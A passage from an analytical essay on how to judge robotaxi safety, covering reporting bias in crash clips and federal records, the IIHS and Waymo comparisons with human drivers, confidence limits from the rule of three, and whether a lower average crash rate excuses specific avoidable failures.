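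If the tester always placed the dummy 6.5 metres away, both vehicles would get full marks. If the careful drivers' limit were 15 mph, a vehicle that always approached at 17 mph would fail on approach speed wherever the dummy appeared.

The scene without a school shows whether the vehicle adjusts to its surroundings. A vehicle that passes at 17 mph in both scenes isn't slowing down for the school. If it passes at 13 mph in both, it is slow enough near children but will probably hold up traffic on every street with parked cars.

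A tester can buy a Tesla but would need Waymo's cooperation or a regulator's order to test one of its robotaxis on a track. The part of the test that measures how the car approaches a hazard can be done without either. An examiner like Alonso could take paid rides past a school at drop-off time and again on a Sunday, and compare the speeds recorded by a GPS logger, without anyone having to step into the road.

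## From single cases to rates

A few paid robotaxi rides past a school can show how those vehicles approached the children there. To say how often robotaxis get such approaches wrong, we need the number of failures and the exposure, meaning how often the vehicles were in situations where they could fail. Video collections and incident lists usually include only the failures.

Suppose there are 40 clips online of one company's robotaxis making bad left turns and 10 of another's. If the first fleet made 4 million left turns and the second made 100,000, the first has one clip per 100,000 turns and the second has one per 10,000. The second fleet's rate of bad left turns is therefore ten times the first's, provided that people are equally likely to film and post a bad turn by either fleet.

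Different fleets' mistakes are probably not equally likely to be filmed and posted online. A fleet that works in a crowded city centre has more bystanders than one in a quiet suburb. Comparisons with human drivers based on posted clips are even less reliable. A robotaxi carries conspicuous sensors and often a company's name, so a bystander knows whose mistake it was and has a reason to post it, while hardly anyone posts a clip of an ordinary grey car making the same turn.

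Official crash reports are similarly unbalanced, because robotaxi companies must report many minor crashes, while human drivers often tell nobody about theirs. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, went unreported to police.

Counting more reports doesn't help if the mileage is missing. Tesla filed the most reports in the federal records that Palit and colleagues analysed, which mix Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles. But Tesla also has far more cars on the road than any robotaxi company, so we can infer almost nothing from its rank about how safely its cars drive. Reports in the same records peak between 2 and 7 pm, but roads are also busy then.

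### The insurers' comparison

The insurer-funded IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is the best outside comparison so far. It compares about 50 million miles driven by driverless Waymos in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excludes freeways for both. The human crashes come from police records, and the Waymo crashes come from federal reports, from which the researchers removed crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police.

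The result depends on that last step. The researchers kept 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their sample, the rate would have been about 7.4, or 83% higher than the human rate. If they had counted only the 25 they were confident about, it would have been 88% lower. Anyone who divides raw federal reports by mileage and compares the rate with police data is making the same comparison as the one that counts all 372 incidents.

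| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
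| Hitting or being hit by a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Any nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |

The overall reduction is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The 40% reduction in being rear-ended is less certain, because its interval includes no difference. This uncertainty matters for defensive driving, since a car that hesitates or stops unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to show anything.

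The study also found a 3% higher rate in Austin, but that is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

Some differences remain in where and when the cars drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymos may spend more time on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans, so Waymos may also drive more at night. Nobody has published the mileage needed to correct for either difference. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is a fair reading.

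### Waymo's own figures

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published Waymo's most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes of this kind than human drivers.

Waymo's online data hub has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure appears to be based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even allowing for chance variation in so small a count, the reduction would be at least 85%.

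| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |

Front-to-rear crashes are now almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. One explanation is that careful driving can prevent most of the crashes a car would cause itself, but can't stop someone else from driving into it. Another is that Waymos sometimes brake where the driver behind doesn't expect it. Both could be true, and separating them would require knowing the vehicles' speeds and the gap between them before each crash.

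Waymo chose the method, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports that journalists at Understanding AI regularly review how Waymo classifies its crashes and occasionally find errors. One of them, Timothy Lee, said there was no obvious crash data that Waymo should have released but hadn't.

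Peer reviewers have examined Waymo's method in papers covering fewer miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) overstates this review by calling the results for 220 million miles peer-reviewed research. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, so Quartz (2026) is wrong to say that the human drivers travelled "identical routes".

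This weighting matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Both approaches are defensible. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and concentrates on dense parts of the city. IIHS makes no such allowance and uses the whole urban area, including Oakland.

Waymo's present rate of 0.67 is 55% lower than the IIHS human rate of 1.49, although the cities and years don't match exactly. The comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because its rate includes every alleged injury while the human rate includes only crashes that reached police records. Waymo seems to have an advantage whichever benchmark is used, though the size of that advantage varies.

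Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented, assuming one injured person per crash. If the estimate allows for unreported crashes by dividing the police figure by 0.68, removing that adjustment would cut the estimate to about 510, so "at least" overstates the result.

Another mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it should.

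Insurance claims offer a partial check, because the injured party makes the claim. Reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), these claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human-driven vehicles. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, they were still 86% and 90% lower, so older human-driven cars don't explain the gap.

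### Comparing kinds of crash without mileage

Most operators publish little or no mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore compares the share of crashes that belongs to each type, which doesn't require mileage. The main comparison is between 828 federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of which involved driverless vehicles, and a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers.

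The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The ranges come from repeating the comparison under different rules for which crashes count and how to weight the human sample.

A smaller share of crashes during turns across traffic doesn't have to mean fewer such crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them during these turns. A robotaxi fleet with 200 crashes over the same distance, also with 20 during these turns, would have half the share but the same rate per mile. Waymo's mileage-based results make it unlikely that a higher crash total explains its smaller share, but that explanation remains possible for other companies.

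Jang also looked at the more serious rear-end crashes. For human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every struck one, but for driverless vehicles there were only 0.12. Without Waymo the figure was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. This suggests that driverless cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead. It can't show that they brake considerately, because abrupt braking would also lower the ratio by causing more of them to be struck.

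A language model coded the crash types from the companies' narratives, and Jang checked its coding. Federal data on where the vehicles touched identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle. The model missed all but seven of them, apparently because it followed the companies' wording, so Jang used the contact data for the rear-end result. The finding about turns still depends on the model's coding, and a check that used a reweighted human sample without that coding could not confirm the difference.

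Injury comparisons should also account for empty seats, because about half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. In the sample, 66% of crashes of human-driven cars involved an injury, compared with 28% of driverless-car crashes, but the driverless figure rises to 44% for cars with passengers. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the gap.

### Tesla, Zoox and China

No comparable crash rate exists for the other robotaxi operators. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, but it doesn't give the mileage or specify which accidents were counted. The claim may be right, but counting every reported incident would have made Waymo look 83% worse than human drivers too, so Tesla's accidents need the same filtering before anyone relies on the comparison.

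Zoox had 53 incidents in the IIHS sample, ten of them possibly police-reportable, but too little mileage has been published to calculate a rate for either number. Engadget reports that Zoox also recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. A recall is good evidence of a particular failure, but not of how often the cars crash.

The federal reporting order doesn't cover driving in China. Engadget mentions a malfunction in Wuhan that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. It would be wrong to count those stops as 100 independent failures, because they had one cause. A mass stoppage also doesn't provide a crash rate.

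### A good average with a bad habit inside it

A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still fail repeatedly at one task. In this invented example, robotaxis drive 100 million miles in a year and have 70 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 380. The robotaxis also meet 20,000 stopped school buses and illegally pass 200 of them, or one in 100. Careful drivers would pass one in 1,000.

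Suppose one illegal pass in 500 injures a child. The fleet's 200 illegal passes a year would then cause an average of 0.4 injury crashes. Fixing the fault completely would reduce the company's annual total from 70 injury crashes to 69.6, and its rate would be 82% below the human rate with or without the fix. The fleet is ten times worse than a careful driver at school buses, but this barely affects the total because such encounters are rare and most illegal passes injure nobody.

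Even two hundred videos of the passes would be consistent with the low injury rate, so neither is a reason to dismiss the other.

Totals can also hide a bad software release. Waymo's hub combines all its driverless miles because smaller groups give less certain results. Jang's insurance paper treats each release as an abrupt change in risk, and finds that even a whole city's record should get only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating that city's rate, with the rest coming from the wider pool. A single release in a single city covers much less driving. If a release lasted a few weeks and made one rare manoeuvre worse, the average would probably never show it.

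Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it can't help in judging the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes.

### Near misses that other people prevented

A vehicle's crash rate can be low partly because other people drive well. If the vehicle's turn forces an oncoming driver to brake hard and that driver stops in time, no crash is recorded.

Suppose a fleet makes a million left turns a year, and in 2% of them an oncoming driver has to brake harder than the comfortable 3.4 metres per second squared. That makes 20,000 cases of hard braking. If drivers fail to brake in time once in 10,000 of these, the turns cause two crashes a year. A fleet that forced hard braking in only 0.2% of turns would cause one crash every five years. It could take years to tell the two fleets apart by their crashes, but someone who watched 1,000 turns by each would expect about 20 cases of hard braking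 from the first and two from the second.

Waymo's comparison omits even some actual collisions. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police databases don't usually list vehicles that weren't hit. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it excludes a crash in which an oncoming driver swerves round a turning Waymo and hits a parked car. So Lee may be right that Waymo releases the data its crash statistics require, but the evidence about its driving choices is still incomplete.

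Fixed cameras at a few junctions could supply much of the data needed to estimate these rates. An analyst would record every left turn by robotaxis and by human drivers, then compare how often each made someone else brake hard and how much time separated the vehicles. Counting every turn removes the bias of selective filming, and using the same junctions makes the traffic comparable. Other drivers sometimes brake hard because they were speeding, but robotaxis and human drivers turning at these junctions both encounter speeding traffic.

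The companies could do this across a whole city, since their sensors already measure how nearby vehicles move. They could define hard braking in advance and publish how often other vehicles do it per 1,000 unprotected turns. For this purpose, that rate would be more informative than another 50 million miles of crash data. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses, so for now the reporting would have to be voluntary or part of a particular investigation.

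### How much a clean record proves

The 3/n limit applied earlier to Waymo's school bus citations in Austin comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

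| Encounters without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause at 1,000 encounters a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a week |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten weeks |

A company that reports 300 school bus encounters without an illegal pass has not ruled out a 1% failure rate. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so one failure in 300 encounters is consistent with a rate of nearly 1.6%.

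The encounters also have to involve the current software and be independent of each other. Passing the same parked bus 300 times in one afternoon is closer to one test than to 300.

The same rule explains why deaths take much longer to study than injuries. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles had 1.49 nonfatal-injury crashes per million miles but only about 0.022 fatal ones, or one in every 45 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 2 million miles without an injury crash to show that its rate was below the human one, and about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show the same for deaths.

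Smaller improvements take much longer to establish. To confirm a 20% reduction in one type of crash, a fleet must drive the distance in which human drivers would have about 54 such crashes, even if its own count is exactly as expected. That distance is 36 million miles for injury crashes and about 2.5 billion for fatal ones.

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough mileage for a statistically significant result on deaths, and doesn't publish them as a separate category. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 6% chance of two or fewer over that distance. Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute for now, but a system could prevent most injuries and still handle some rare, deadly situation badly. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Schneier cites *Driving to Safety*,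 a 2016 paper on how many miles such comparisons require, as an argument for using other measures alongside them.

### Whether "safer on average" answers the complaint

After a bad turn or a collision with a child, a company's defenders often say that its cars crash less than people do. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* puts this well about the Santa Monica case: "The human driver is the control group." If the robotaxis disappeared, most of their passengers would still travel, many with human drivers who injure people more often. Judging the technology by its worst videos could therefore lead to more injuries.

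Dr Slotkin, quoted in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, compares the results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

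Schneier quotes a critic's objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues themselves say that beating the human average doesn't make a deployment safe.

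The critics' best argument, though, is that some collisions were avoidable. A child hit by a car that could easily have been going slower has a complaint, no matter how many collisions the fleet prevented elsewhere. We accept this in medicine, where a drug's maker must recall a contaminated batch even though the drug may save thousands of lives. An autonomous-vehicle company also has less excuse than an individual driver, because it can correct the same mistake in every car.

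Both sides are right about different decisions. The average matters a great deal when a city decides whether to allow robotaxis at all, because that depends mostly on what would replace them. The average doesn't help in judging whether a particular car should have slowed down, which depends on what a careful driver would have done and on the downsides of slowing down. Waymo says its own figures aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

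The average crash rate matters again when someone proposes a remedy. If a city suspended the whole service over a fault near schools and human drivers replaced every robotaxi mile, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's figures, or a little under one more on the harsher comparison with the IIHS human rate. A regulator would have to weigh those crashes against the harm to children that the suspension would prevent. A lower speed limit for robotaxis outside schools at drop-off time would protect many of the same children and keep almost all of the service's safety benefit, so the average is a weak reason to refuse it.
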